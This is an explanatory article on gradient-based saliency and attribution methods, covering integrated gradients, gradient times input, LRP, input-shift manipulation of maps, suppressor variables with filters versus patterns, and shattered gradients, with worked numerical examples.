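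In *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) faded 2,500 ImageNet images in from a plain background and tracked the gradients and the logit of the labelled class in three networks. They split each image's path into a steep part, where the logit made the first 90% of its rise, and a flat part after that. In their detailed example, the gradient shrank in the flat part but stayed well above zero. Because the flat part is long, it contributed more to the integrated gradients than the steep part did in all three networks.

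They also tested which part ranks pixels better. They blanked pixels from the top of each ranking and, separately, from the bottom, and measured the area between the two curves of the network's output. A larger area means a better ranking.

| Network | α at 90% of the rise | Contribution of flat part ÷ steep part | Area, steep part | Area, flat part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.28 | 2.5 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
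| ResNet-50 | 0.38 | 1.8 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| VGG-19 | 0.49 | 1.7 | 0.14 | 0.08 |

A plain gradient map is computed at α = 1, the far end of the flat part. Going by these figures, saturation in image classifiers more often produces a poor ranking of pixels than the exact zeros seen in the small examples. Miglani and colleagues also found that attributions from the flat part were visibly noisier. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) reports a similar contrast. For one image, it describes the explanation from the gradients at α = 0.02 alone as excellent, though this is a judgement by eye.

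Shrikumar and colleagues trained a convolutional network on MNIST digits, then tried to turn one digit into another by erasing up to a fifth of each image's pixels, which they chose using different attribution methods. Integrated gradients worked about as well as gradient times input, so the researchers inferred that saturation is uncommon on MNIST.

But heavy saturation could produce the same tie. If the gradient is the same along the whole path, nothing has saturated, and the average equals the gradient at the end. If the logit is flat along almost the whole path, most of the averaged gradients are saturated, so the average again resembles the gradient at the end. Plotting the logit against α would distinguish the two cases, because the curve is a straight line in the first and levels off early in the second.

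## What changes when the gradient is multiplied by the input?

Gradient times input is the input gradient multiplied, value by value, by the input itself. Each input value xᵢ receives the number

xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ,

usually with its sign. In the earlier example, S = 3a + 0.5b at a = 0, b = 4, the products are (0, 2), so all the credit goes to b, which did supply the whole score. One extra multiplication thus seems to turn a measure of sensitivity into a measure of contribution.

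Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, proposed multiplying the gradient by the input because it made the maps look much better. They also interpreted each product as one input value's share of a drop in the score. Setting every input value to zero would lower the score by Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ, according to the first-order Taylor approximation at x.

The prediction can fail badly. In an example from the same paper, a small network outputs 0.1 at the input (−1, −1). Its only ReLU unit is inactive there, so both derivatives and both products are zero. Setting the inputs to zero activates the unit and raises the output to 0.5. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) mentions gradient times input as a method that can address saturation, but the product is still zero wherever the derivative is zero.

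### When the products add up to the score

For a linear score without a bias, S = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ, each product wᵢxᵢ is exactly the amount by which the score falls when xᵢ is set to zero, and the products sum to the score. Ancona and colleagues prove that several other methods give the same values on linear models, including integrated gradients with a zero reference and removing one feature at a time. They also prove that a model must be linear for the attributions in every group of features to add up to the effect of setting the whole group to zero.

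A ReLU network without biases (the constants added to the weighted sums) keeps part of this property. Doubling every input value doubles every weighted sum in the first layer. Each ReLU then passes on the doubled value, or zero as before, and so on up to the score, which doubles too. In general S(kx) = k · S(x) for any k > 0. Differentiating both sides with respect to k at k = 1 gives

Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ = S(x),

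so the products add up to the score.

Biases break the equality. The two-unit network from the first section, S = 3 · ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 1) − 2 · ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂), has one bias of −1:

| Input | Gradient | Products | Sum of products | Score | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (6, 3) | (6, 6) | 12 | 9 | −3 |
| (4, 1) | (2, 9) | (8, 9) | 17 | 14 | −3 |

The remainder is the bias, −1, times the derivative of the score with respect to the bias, which is 3 at both inputs. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, prove the general rule for ReLU networks:

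S(x) = Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ + Σⱼ bⱼ · ∂S/∂bⱼ.

The proof treats each bias as the weight of an extra input that always equals 1, so the network has no biases left and the previous result applies.

The full-gradient method reports the bias terms along with the input gradient. In a convolutional layer the same bias acts at every position, so its terms form a small map of where in the image the bias mattered. FullGrad combines the input products and all these bias maps into a single map by taking their absolute values, rescaling each to run from 0 to 1, enlarging them to the size of the image and adding them. On ImageNet, blacking out the pixels that FullGrad ranked lowest changed the network's output less than blacking out those ranked lowest by plain gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients or Grad-CAM. But after the absolute values and rescaling, the terms no longer sum exactly to the output,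 so this result is stronger evidence that the biases carry useful information than it is for the decomposition.

The remainder is often large. Srinivas and Fleuret observed that batch normalisation, a common layer type that rescales activations using stored averages, acts as a source of hidden biases, often much larger than the explicit ones. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, measured how much biases matter by training three ImageNet classifiers with and without them. In a network without biases the gradient is the same at every point between a zero input and x, so gradient times input equals integrated gradients with a zero reference. They compared the two attributions on the validation images:

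| Network | Top-5 accuracy, with / without biases | Mean relative difference, with / without biases |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21% / 78.54% | 79.0% / 1.2% |
| VGG16 | 90.44% / 90.25% | 97.8% / 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 92.56% / 91.12% | 93.8% / 0.0% |

The small differences that remain without biases come from approximating the integral numerically. In ordinary networks, gradient times input is a poor substitute for integrated gradients. Someone who needs exact sums can train a network without biases, with a modest loss of accuracy, but this doesn't help with an existing network.

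The products can also divide the credit badly even when their sum is correct. The function min(a, b) from the previous section needs no biases, and at (1, 3) its products are (1, 0), which add up to the output of 1. But b gets no credit, even though the output depends on it.

Hesse and colleagues also tested how well the products rank pixels in the AlexNet without biases. They blurred a growing share of the image, starting with the lowest-ranked pixels, and recorded the logit of the target class, which should stay high if the ranking is good. The logit averaged 7.38 with the products, 3.87 with the plain gradient and 3.81 with a random ranking. This test depends on the signs of the attributions. Two further tests ranked pixels only by the size of their attributions. The plain gradient was nearly as good as the products in one (19.75 against 21.83, where higher is better) and slightly better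 in the other (11.25 against 11.68, where lower is better).

Most of the gain in this experiment therefore seems to come from the sign. A pixel with a positive derivative but a negative value lowers the score compared with setting that pixel to zero, and the product is negative as well. The gain may not carry over to larger networks with biases. On Inception-v3, Ancona and colleagues found that all the gradient-based methods they tried, including this one, poorly predicted the sign of a pixel's effect.

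### The link with layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a family of methods from 2015 that was designed without explicit use of gradients. It starts with the score at the output and hands it back layer by layer. Each unit divides its share, called relevance, among its inputs in proportion to what each input added to the unit's weighted sum. In the version called ε-LRP, input i receives from unit j

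rᵢ = rⱼ · wⱼᵢxᵢ / (Σₖ wⱼₖxₖ + bⱼ),

plus a small number ε in the denominator that prevents division by zero. An input that feeds several units adds up what it gets from each.

In the two-unit network at (1, 2), the score is 9 and only the first unit is active, so it receives all 9. Its weighted sum is 2 + 2 − 1 = 3, so x₁ gets 9 · 2/3 = 6, x₂ gets 9 · 2/3 = 6, and the bias gets 9 · (−1/3) = −3. These are the products and the remainder from the table above.

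Ancona and colleagues prove that ε-LRP equals gradient times input whenever all the network's nonlinearities are ReLUs. They show that ε-LRP amounts to a backward pass that replaces each nonlinearity's slope with the ratio of its output to its input. For a ReLU, the ratio and the slope are both 1 if the unit is active and 0 if it is not. The proof requires that the bias stay in the denominator, where it absorbs part of the relevance, and that ε be small enough to ignore. Sarpong and Commey list the equivalence for ReLU networks without biases, a narrower condition than the proof needs.

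With other nonlinearities, the two methods can differ greatly. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + exp(−z)), is about 0.5 near z = 0, so at z = 0.01 the ratio of output to input is about 50, while the slope is 0.25. In experiments by Ancona and colleagues, ε-LRP failed to give meaningful maps for sigmoid networks because the attributions were concentrated on a few features.

For ReLU networks, ε-LRP is equivalent to gradient times input, so their maps always agree and ε-LRP can't serve as an independent check. Any objection to one method also applies to the other.

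### Shifting the inputs

Multiplying by the input makes the result depend on where zero lies on the input scale, which is set during data preparation. Some programs scale pixel values from 0 to 1, others scale them from −1 to 1, and others subtract the average colour of the data set. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) based the main objection to the method on this dependence in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*.

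Take a single unit with weights (2, 1) and no bias. At the input (1, 0) the output is 2 and the products are (2, 0). Now subtract 1 from both inputs and raise the bias by 3. The unit receives (0, −1) and outputs

2 · 0 + 1 · (−1) + 3 = 2,

as before. The change of bias cancels the shift for every other input too, so the unit treats the original data exactly as it did, and its gradient is still (2, 1). But the products are now (0, −1). The feature that had all the credit has none, and the other appears to count against the output.

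The same trick works on a whole network. If the input is shifted by m, replacing each bias b in the first layer with b − wᵀm leaves every activation unchanged. Kindermans and colleagues propose a requirement called input invariance, which says that a transformation of the input that doesn't affect the network shouldn't affect the saliency map either.

An experiment on MNIST used two copies of a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLU units. One copy received digits coded from 0 to 1, and the other received the same digits coded from −1 to 0, with its biases adjusted to compensate. Both were 98.3% accurate. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation each gave identical maps for the two networks, but gradient times input gave different maps. Integrated gradients gave different maps when the reference was a vector of zeros and identical maps when it was a black image, which was coded as 0 for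 one network and −1 for the other.

A less uniform shift could plant a picture in the map. When they added an image of a checkered box to every digit and cancelled it in the biases, the box appeared in the maps of gradient times input and of integrated gradients with either reference. They then worked backwards from a drawing of a cat. To make the product at a pixel equal a desired value ŝ, one solves (x + m) · ∂S/∂x = ŝ for the shift:

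m = ŝ / (∂S/∂x) − x.

If the derivative is 0.5 and the desired product is 0.2, the input must be 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4, so a pixel with a value of 0.2 must shift by 0.2. Limiting the shift to between −0.3 and 0.3 kept the digit visible. The resulting maps showed a cat as the explanation for a digit, although the network's predictions did not change.

Averaging over noise doesn't help. Kindermans and colleagues found that SmoothGrad behaves like whatever method it averages. It gave the same map for both networks when applied to plain gradients, but different maps when applied to gradient times input.

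The cat is less surprising than it looks, because every image the altered network receives contains a faint cat. Kindermans and colleagues concede that a person who looked at these images would notice it, but they point out that the same manipulation, or an innocent mistake of the same kind, would be hard to spot in audio or text. The plain shift from one coding to another is more worrying in practice, because both codings are common and the shift can happen without anyone intending harm.

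### Black pixels and borrowed edges

Multiplying by the input also causes a problem when the input isn't shifted. If the coding sets black to 0, the product at a black pixel is 0 whatever the derivative. *SmoothGrad* gives the example of a black ball on a white background. A classifier may recognise the ball correctly and respond strongly to every pixel of it, but the ball never appears in the map. If the coding sets white to 0, the background vanishes instead, and if it subtracts the average colour, pixels of that colour vanish. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge a milder form of the problem as a limitation of their own approach, where features close to zero tend to receive low scores.

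Multiplying by the input can also add edges to the map that come from the image rather than the gradient. Suppose the derivative is 0.1 everywhere in a region, while the pixel values are 0.2 on the left of a border and 0.9 on the right. The products are 0.02 and 0.09, so the map has a sharp edge even though the gradient is constant. Users tend to prefer the sharper map, but *SmoothGrad* cautions that it is unclear how much of the sharpness comes from the image itself.

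Adebayo and colleagues tested how much saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the weights of an Inception-v3 classifier with random ones, block by block from the output down, and recomputed the maps for a photograph of a bird. The gradient-times-input map still showed the bird's outline after they had randomised several blocks. In numerical comparisons, the ranking of pixels by absolute value stayed similar to the original, but the ranking by signed value lost all correlation with it almost as soon as the top layers were random. Much of the visible shape therefore did not depend on what the network had learned, although the signs did.

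In another test they trained networks on data with shuffled labels. The networks memorised over 95% of the training labels but did no better than chance on new images. Their gradient-times-input maps for MNIST digits still showed the digit. This is unavoidable when the background pixels are zero, because their products with the gradient are zero whatever the weights are. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) also reports that the shape of a 3 remained visible in the map of a network trained on randomised data. A modification of the method removed it. A recognisable digit in such a map is therefore not evidence that the network has learned anything about digits.

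### Is zero a reference input?

Any contribution needs a reference point, and defenders of gradient times input can reply that the method has one, the all-zero input. Ancona and colleagues interpret both gradient times input and LRP this way.

The reply fully explains the result for the shifted unit. After the shift, an input of (0, 0) corresponds to the old (1, 1), where the output is 3. The actual input, formerly (1, 0), gives 2. It differs from the new zero only in its second feature, so that feature accounts for the whole difference of −1, and the products (0, −1) are correct. The original products (2, 0) are also correct, relative to the old zero. The maps for the MNIST networks differ because zero means black in one coding and white in the other, so each map compares the image with a different reference.

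The same reasoning applies to the black ball, since only the white background differs from an all-black image. Comparing the photograph with an all-white image would show the ball's contribution. The comparison with black also explains the borrowed edge, because a bright pixel differs more from black than a dim one does.

This shows that the method can be consistent, but it leaves the choice of reference to whoever wrote the preprocessing code. Ancona and colleagues coded MNIST from −1 for the background to 1 for the strokes, so their zero was a mid-grey, neither background nor stroke. They defend zero because networks, even those with biases, often give scores near zero for an all-zero input, and they call the choice "reasonable, although arbitrary". One forward pass can check this for a given network. The shifted unit fails because its output at zero is 3. Zero has a clearer meaning in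 some data, such as one-hot encoded DNA, where it marks an absent letter.

A better remedy is to state the reference x′ openly, as Sarpong and Commey recommend for all such methods, and to use

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂S/∂xᵢ.

If x′ shifts along with the data, the result no longer depends on the coding. In the example, x′ moves from (0, 0) to (−1, −1), the difference x − x′ remains (1, 0), and the products are (2, 0) in both cases. This is why integrated gradients passed the MNIST test with a black image as the reference. They failed with the checkered box because the reference was still a uniform image, while the old black image now corresponded to the box. Stating the reference removes the ambiguity, but someone still has to choose it.

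The method also assumes that the gradient at x stays the same all the way to the reference, and no choice of reference fixes the errors this causes. In the two-unit network at (1, 2), the products add up to 12, but the score is 9 at (1, 2) and 0 at (0, 0), so 12 is wrong even when zero is the intended reference. The large gaps that Hesse and colleagues measured in ordinary ImageNet networks are errors of this kind, since integrated gradients do add up to the true difference. The reply therefore meets the objection for linear scores, but only partly for the networks that people want to explain.

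Adding the bias terms corrects the total, but how that total is divided still depends on how the inputs are coded. For the unit with weights (2, 1), the shift raises the bias term from 0 to 3 and lowers the sum of the input products from 2 to −1. Srinivas and Fleuret argue that some conflict of this sort is inevitable for saliency maps. As long as the same units stay active, a ReLU network with D inputs is a linear function with D weights and a constant. A map that stays the same throughout such a region, as the plain gradient does, has only D numbers to describe these D + 1, so it cannot in general determine the output. Gradient times input changes with every change of x, and in a network with biases it does not determine the output either.

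## Why do the weights of a linear model highlight features that carry no signal?

The gradient of a linear score without a bias can highlight a feature that carries no information about the quantity the model predicts. This can happen even though the gradient has none of the faults described so far. It never saturates, and its products with the input add up to the score.

Suppose two sensors record

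x₁ = s + d,

x₂ = d,

where s is the signal that a model should recover and d is a disturbance, independent of s. In a brain recording, s might be the response to a picture and d the heartbeat. Subtracting the second reading from the first recovers the signal perfectly:

y = x₁ − x₂ = (s + d) − d = s.

The weights and the gradient of this readout are both (1, −1). A saliency map drawn from absolute values would show the two sensors as equally bright, although x₂ contains no signal. Multiplying the gradient by the input doesn't help, because the disturbance appears in both products. At s = 1 and d = 2, the readings are (3, 2) and the products are (3, −2).

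The sensor that carries no signal can even get the larger weight. If the second sensor picks up the heartbeat at half strength, so that x₂ = 0.5d, the perfect readout is x₁ − 2x₂.

### Filters and patterns

*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) calls the weights a filter because they extract the signal from the data. It contrasts the filter with the pattern, which describes how strongly the signal appears in each input. In the example, the filter is (1, −1) and the pattern is (1, 0).

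The two differ because a filter has to cancel the disturbance as well as respond to the signal. The heartbeat reaches both sensors equally, so it cancels only if w₁ + w₂ = 0, which fixes the direction of the weights regardless of how the signal reaches the sensors. If x₂ also contained half the signal, the readout would be 2x₁ − 2x₂, which points the same way. If only the second sensor recorded the signal, with x₁ = d and x₂ = d − s, the readout would again be x₁ − x₂. We therefore can't tell from the weights (1, −1) which sensor contains the signal.

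The missing information is in the data. To find the pattern a, write each input as a multiple of the output plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with the output:

x = a · y + remainder.

Taking the covariance of both sides with y removes the remainder and leaves Cov(x, y) = a · Var(y). Since y = wᵀx, the covariance Cov(x, y) equals Cov(x) w, where Cov(x) is the matrix of covariances between the inputs. Hence

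a = Cov(x) w / Var(y).

For a check, let Var(s) = 1 and Var(d) = 4. Then x₁ has variance 5, x₂ has variance 4, and their covariance is 4, because they share only d. Multiplying the matrix by the weights gives

5 · 1 + 4 · (−1) = 1 for x₁,

4 · 1 + 4 · (−1) = 0 for x₂.

The output has variance 1, so the pattern is (1, 0), as it should be.

Haufe and colleagues prove that this pattern is the only one whose remainder is uncorrelated with the output. For a model with several outputs, the formula becomes A = Cov(x) W Cov(y)⁻¹, with one column per output. If the inputs are uncorrelated, each entry of the pattern is the weight times that input's variance, divided by the variance of the output, so filters and patterns mark the same features. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph and neighbouring sensors on a scalp are strongly correlated, so filters and patterns for these data can look quite different.

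### Suppressors in brain imaging

Statisticians call a feature like x₂ a suppressor variable. It has no association with the target, but it improves the prediction by removing noise from another feature. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example in which a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model subtracts an age-dependent baseline, which gives age a weight even though age alone doesn't predict the disease. Lighting could play the same role in photographs.

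Researchers noticed the problem in brain imaging because they used the same models for two purposes. An electrode on the scalp records a weighted sum of many electrical sources, including ones that have nothing to do with the experiment. A brain-computer interface for a paralysed patient needs a filter that extracts one of these sources accurately. But neuroscientists also read classifier weights as maps of where the brain does something, which requires the pattern instead. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who relied on classifier weights could cut the wrong tissue.

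In their two-dimensional example, the averages of two classes differ by 3 in the first channel and are equal in the second, and the noise in the two channels is correlated. The first channel alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the class label, and the second has 0.04. The best linear classifier reaches a correlation of 0.92 by giving the second channel, which has no class information, twice the weight of the first.

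They then simulated 100 data sets with 64 sensors in a square grid. The signal appeared in the upper left and lower left corners, and a much stronger disturbance appeared in the upper left and upper right. They trained logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, and measured how well its weights and the corresponding patterns correlated with the true pattern of the signal:

| Map | Correlation with the true pattern |
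|---|---|
| Weights, no penalty | 0.44 |
| Weights, penalty on absolute size | 0.65 |
| Weights, penalty on squared size | 0.76 |
| Patterns, all versions | 0.96 to 0.99 |

All the weight maps had a bright patch in the upper right corner, where there was no signal. The penalties made the weights simpler and brought them closer to the truth, but did not remove the patch.

The true pattern is unknown in real recordings, so Haufe and colleagues tested whether the maps were physically plausible. They extracted five components with a strong alpha rhythm from a five-minute, 59-electrode recording of a person resting with closed eyes. For each component, they searched for the single source in the brain that best explained the pattern, and did the same for the filter. The fitted sources reproduced the patterns with correlations of at least 0.96, but the filters with correlations of at most 0.56.

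In the simulation, the plain covariance between each sensor and the class label, computed without any classifier, recovered the signal as well as the patterns did. Haufe and colleagues prove that for a model fitted by ordinary least squares, this covariance and the pattern are the same up to scale. This complicates the case for patterns, because the pattern of such a model can be computed, up to scale, from the data without the model.

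### PatternNet and PatternAttribution

Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) brought the argument to deep networks in *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks*. They reasoned that a method that gives the wrong answer for a linear model, the simplest neural network, deserves little trust on a network with millions of weights. The deconvnet and guided backpropagation differ from the gradient only at the ReLUs, so for a linear model, which has none, all three methods return the filter.

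Their remedy treats each unit of a network as a small linear model with its own signal and disturbance. A signal estimator is a rule that splits the unit's input x into an estimated signal S(x) and a remainder. Kindermans and colleagues show that earlier methods contain such a rule implicitly. Gradient times input treats the whole input as signal. The deconvnet and guided backpropagation assume that the signal points in the direction of the weights. The third option is to use the pattern. At the readings (3, 2), where the true signal is (1, 0) and the true disturbance is (2, 2), the three rules give:

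| Rule | Estimated signal | Remainder | Signal times weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole input: S(x) = x | (3, 2) | (0, 0) | (3, −2) |
| Weight direction: S(x) = w · y / wᵀw | (0.5, −0.5) | (2.5, 2.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Pattern: S(x) = a · y | (1, 0) | (2, 2) | (1, 0) |

The last column adds up to the output of 1 in every row, so checking the sum cannot tell a good rule from a bad one. Kindermans and colleagues therefore test whether any signal is left in the remainder. Their quality measure is

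ρ(S) = 1 − max_v corr(wᵀx, vᵀ(x − S(x))),

where v is the set of weights that best predicts the unit's output from the remainder. With the variances used above, the weight-direction rule leaves s/2 + d in both places. This has a correlation of 0.24 with the signal, so the rule scores 0.76. The pattern rule leaves only d and scores a perfect 1. The measure cannot judge the whole-input rule, which leaves no remainder, even though that rule counts all of the disturbance as signal.

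Requiring zero correlation between the output and the remainder leads straight back to the formula of Haufe and colleagues. A ReLU needs one change. Since it replaces negative sums with zero, its weights have to cancel the disturbance only for inputs that activate the unit. Kindermans and colleagues therefore estimate separate patterns for active and inactive cases. The active one is

a₊ = (E₊[xy] − E₊[x] · E[y]) / (wᵀE₊[xy] − wᵀE₊[x] · E[y]),

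where E₊ is the average over inputs that activate the unit, E is the average over all inputs, and y is the weighted sum before the ReLU. The denominator scales the pattern so that wᵀa₊ = 1.

PatternNet runs a backward pass with a₊ in place of each unit's weights to estimate the signal in the image. PatternAttribution instead uses the weights multiplied element by element by a₊ to map contributions to the score. In the two-sensor example, x₂ is dark in both results. Once the patterns are known, each map requires one backward pass.

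Kindermans and colleagues tested the method on VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier with 16 layers of weights. They fitted the patterns on half of the training images and the vectors v on the other half, and scored the rules on the 50,000 validation images. The weight-direction rule removed some of the signal in the first layer, but in higher layers it was hardly better than a random direction. The patterns did much better throughout. Using separate patterns for active units made little difference in the convolutional layers but helped in the fully connected layers at the end.

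This suggests that units in a real network use much of their weight to cancel disturbances, as the sensors' readout does. A second experiment tested whether the finished maps are better, which the first did not show. Kindermans and colleagues divided each image into patches of 9 by 9 pixels and replaced the 100 highest-ranked patches, about 16% of the image, one after another with their average colour. They recorded the probability of the original class as they did so, and a faster fall in that probability indicates that the map ranked the patches better.

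The probability fell fastest, by a wide margin, with the two-case pattern rule. The whole-input rule came next, followed by the weight-direction rule, the single-pattern rule and a random order. The single-pattern rule had scored well above the weight-direction rule on individual units, so a good score there evidently doesn't guarantee a good map. Removing a suppressor also harms a prediction, so PatternAttribution's win in the patch test is not evidence that it marks only the signal.

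Later work found that PatternAttribution, like guided backpropagation, has little class sensitivity. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) report in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* that both pattern methods have shown weaknesses on XAI-TRIS, a set of artificial images with known suppressor pixels. In these images the class depends on small block shapes, and smoothed background noise creates the suppressors.

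Their own method, PatternLocal, computes a pattern for one prediction at a time. It approximates the model near the input by a linear function and then applies the pattern formula to that function, using training examples from the neighbourhood. They illustrate it with three sensors,

x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d, x₃ = d,

where the class is the sign of s₁ · s₂. The function (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃) recovers this product exactly, and its gradient is (s₂, s₁, s₁ − s₂). At s₁ = 1 and s₂ = −1 the gradient is (−1, 1, 2), so the sensor that records only the disturbance is the brightest. The pattern formula gives it zero, because the covariance of x₃ with the linear approximation is Var(d) · (s₂ − s₁ + (s₁ − s₂)) = 0.

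This calculation uses the covariances of the whole data set. In a very small round neighbourhood, the inputs vary almost independently, and the pattern becomes the gradient again. The neighbourhood must therefore be wide enough to keep the correlations but narrow enough for the linear approximation to hold. Gjølbye and colleagues report that, after extensive tuning, PatternLocal consistently outperformed other methods on XAI-TRIS. PatternLocal needs representative training data and usually a coarser description of the image, such as patches instead of pixels.

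### Should a suppressor count as important?

In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), Haufe, Wilming and their co-workers call a feature important only if it is statistically dependent on the target. Haufe and colleagues call this the statistical association property in a paper revised in 2026, and argue that most purposes of explanation require it. Without it, a doctor who sees a map highlight tissue unrelated to the disease may reject a model that works perfectly. A scientist may think a suppressor is a newly discovered association with the target. In a hiring model, a weight on sex could mean that the model uses a link between sex and the target, or that it removes the influence of sex from another feature.

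Few popular methods have the property. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked this out for two features whose noise has standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation c, where only the first feature depends on the class. The best weights are in the ratio

1 : −c · σ₁/σ₂.

With variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the suppressor's weight is −1.01 times the informative feature's. Gradients, integrated gradients, and tests that measure the loss in accuracy after deleting or shuffling a feature all assign importance to the suppressor, while its value in the pattern is exactly zero.

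The opposing view is that the model uses x₂, so a description of the model must show it. If the second sensor fails and reads 0, the output becomes s + d, and most of its variance is heartbeat. An engineer who removed that sensor because its pattern was zero would ruin the readout. Haufe and colleagues accept that a developer who wants to prune unused features needs to know every feature the model uses. But they argue that the model is insensitive to a suppressor, because the model's output is statistically independent of the suppressor.

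Both statements about sensitivity are correct, but they refer to different changes. If the heart beats harder and d rises by 1, both readings rise by 1 and the output stays the same. If someone raises only the second reading by 1, the output falls by 1. The gradient describes this second change, which depends only on the function. The output's independence from d also depends on the data the function normally receives.

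Patterns fail in the opposite direction when a model ignores a feature. Compare the perfect readout with a cruder one that uses only the first sensor:

| Readout | Gradient | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ − x₂ | (1, −1) | (1, 0) |
| x₁ alone | (1, 0) | (1, 0.8) |

The pattern marks x₂ only for the model that doesn't use it, because that model's cruder output still contains the heartbeat, which is correlated with x₂. Haufe and colleagues anticipated this in 2013 and advised checking how accurately a model extracts the signal before interpreting its pattern. Still, this result means that a pattern can't serve as a list of the features a model uses, and that for a poor model it doesn't reliably exclude suppressors either.

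There is a similar dispute over Shapley values, which divide a prediction among features by averaging the effect of adding each feature in every possible order. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek et al., 2020) argues that the right version depends on the purpose. The "interventional" version changes a feature without changing the others. For a linear model, it gives each feature its weight times its difference from its mean, which is (3, −2) for the two sensors at (3, 2) if their means are zero. The "observational" version uses the output one would expect after learning a feature's value, given how features occur together.

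In experiments by Chen and colleagues, neither version was better throughout. For loan applicants, resetting the features that the interventional version ranked highest lowered the predicted risk of default far more than resetting those the observational version ranked highest. For gene data with a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, the observational version found more of the 40. But in a model of mortality, the observational version gave importance to body mass index, which the model did not use. Chen and colleagues consider faithfulness to the model the better choice for most explanations. Sarpong and Commey report the usual objection that changing one of several correlated features tests the model on inputs that never occur.

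The suppressor still gets some credit when the attribution is true to the data. If s and d are normally distributed with the variances above, the observational values at (3, 2) are 0.8 for x₁ and 0.2 for x₂. The second sensor gets credit because it becomes informative once the first is known. Given x₁ = 3 alone, the expected signal is 0.6, but adding x₂ = 2 shows that it is 1. *cc-Shapley* (2026) describes suppression as an association that appears only after conditioning on another feature.

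The same paper points out that looking at one feature at a time can miss features that matter jointly. This is a problem for the statistical association property as Haufe and colleagues define it. In the three-sensor example of Gjølbye and colleagues, the class is the sign of s₁ · s₂, and s₂ is positive or negative with equal probability whatever x₁ is. So x₁ alone is independent of the class, and x₂ alone is too, by the same argument. Taken literally, the property would mean that none of the three sensors is important, even though two of them contain the signal.

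## Why do the input gradients of deep networks look like noise?

A linear model's gradient map can look grainy because the model's weights cancel disturbances in the input, often by taking opposite signs at neighbouring pixels. Researchers have proposed several other causes of noise in the maps of deep networks, though they do not all mean the same thing by "noise".

A gradient map can vary from pixel to pixel, with bright and dark pixels side by side and no visible pattern. The gradient can also vary from input to input, so that two nearly identical images have different maps. Either kind of variation can occur without the other. The score S = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ with random weights has the same gradient at every input, but its map looks like static. A score that depends only on an image's average brightness gives every pixel the same derivative, so its map is a uniform grey. If that score zigzags as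 the brightness rises, the shade of grey can change sharply between nearly identical images. Users complain about variation between pixels, while the best-known theory is about variation between inputs.

### Shattered gradients in untrained networks

The theory comes from research on why very deep networks are hard to train. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) built networks that map one number to another, so the gradient is a single derivative that can be plotted as a curve. Each hidden layer had 200 ReLU units, and the weights were random, as they are before training. They computed the derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2.

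With one hidden layer, the curve resembles brown noise, the path of a random walk. In this network, unit i becomes active once x exceeds a threshold bᵢ, so the derivative is

df/dx = Σ wᵢ, summed over the units with bᵢ < x.

In a ReLU network with one hidden layer and a single input x, the units switch on one at a time as x increases, and each adds a random weight to the derivative of the output. Neighbouring inputs share most of their active units, so their derivatives are similar. With 24 layers, the derivative plotted against x resembles white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the one before. Balduzzi and colleagues call such gradients shattered.

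Their explanation counts paths through the network. A path passes through one unit in each layer. By the chain rule, the derivative is the sum, over all paths, of the product of the weights along the path, and a path counts only if all its units are active. Take L layers of N units, with weights that have a mean of zero and a variance of 2/N, a standard choice. If an input activates half the units in each layer, (N/2)^L paths are active. Each product of L weights has a variance of (2/N)^L, so the derivative has a variance of

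(N/2)^L · (2/N)^L = 1.

Now take two inputs. The products along two different paths are uncorrelated, so only the co-active paths, those active for both inputs, contribute to the covariance. If each input activates its half of the units as if by coin flips, a quarter of the units in each layer are active for both. The covariance is then

(N/4)^L · (2/N)^L = 1/2^L.

This is also the correlation, because both variances are 1. Every additional layer halves it.

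Residual networks have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, so a path can bypass any layer. At each layer, the bypass contributes 1 to both the variance and the covariance of the gradients, and the path through the units contributes 1 to the variance and ½ to the covariance. After L layers, the correlation between the gradients at two different inputs is therefore (1.5/2)^L = (3/4)^L, which still shrinks exponentially with depth.

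Batch normalisation changes this, because it rescales what enters each layer to a fixed variance. The sum carried along the skip connections keeps growing, so each new layer makes up a smaller share of it and disturbs the gradient less. Some networks also multiply each layer's output by a small factor β before adding it. With both changes, the correlation falls roughly as 1/(β√L). This expression gives a rate rather than exact values. For β = 0.1 and 100 layers it equals 1, whereas the full calculation gives about 0.7. The full calculations give these correlations:

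| Layers | No skip connections | Skip connections | With batch normalisation, β = 1 | With batch normalisation, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.96 |
| 24 | 0.00000006 | 0.001 | 0.23 | 0.90 |
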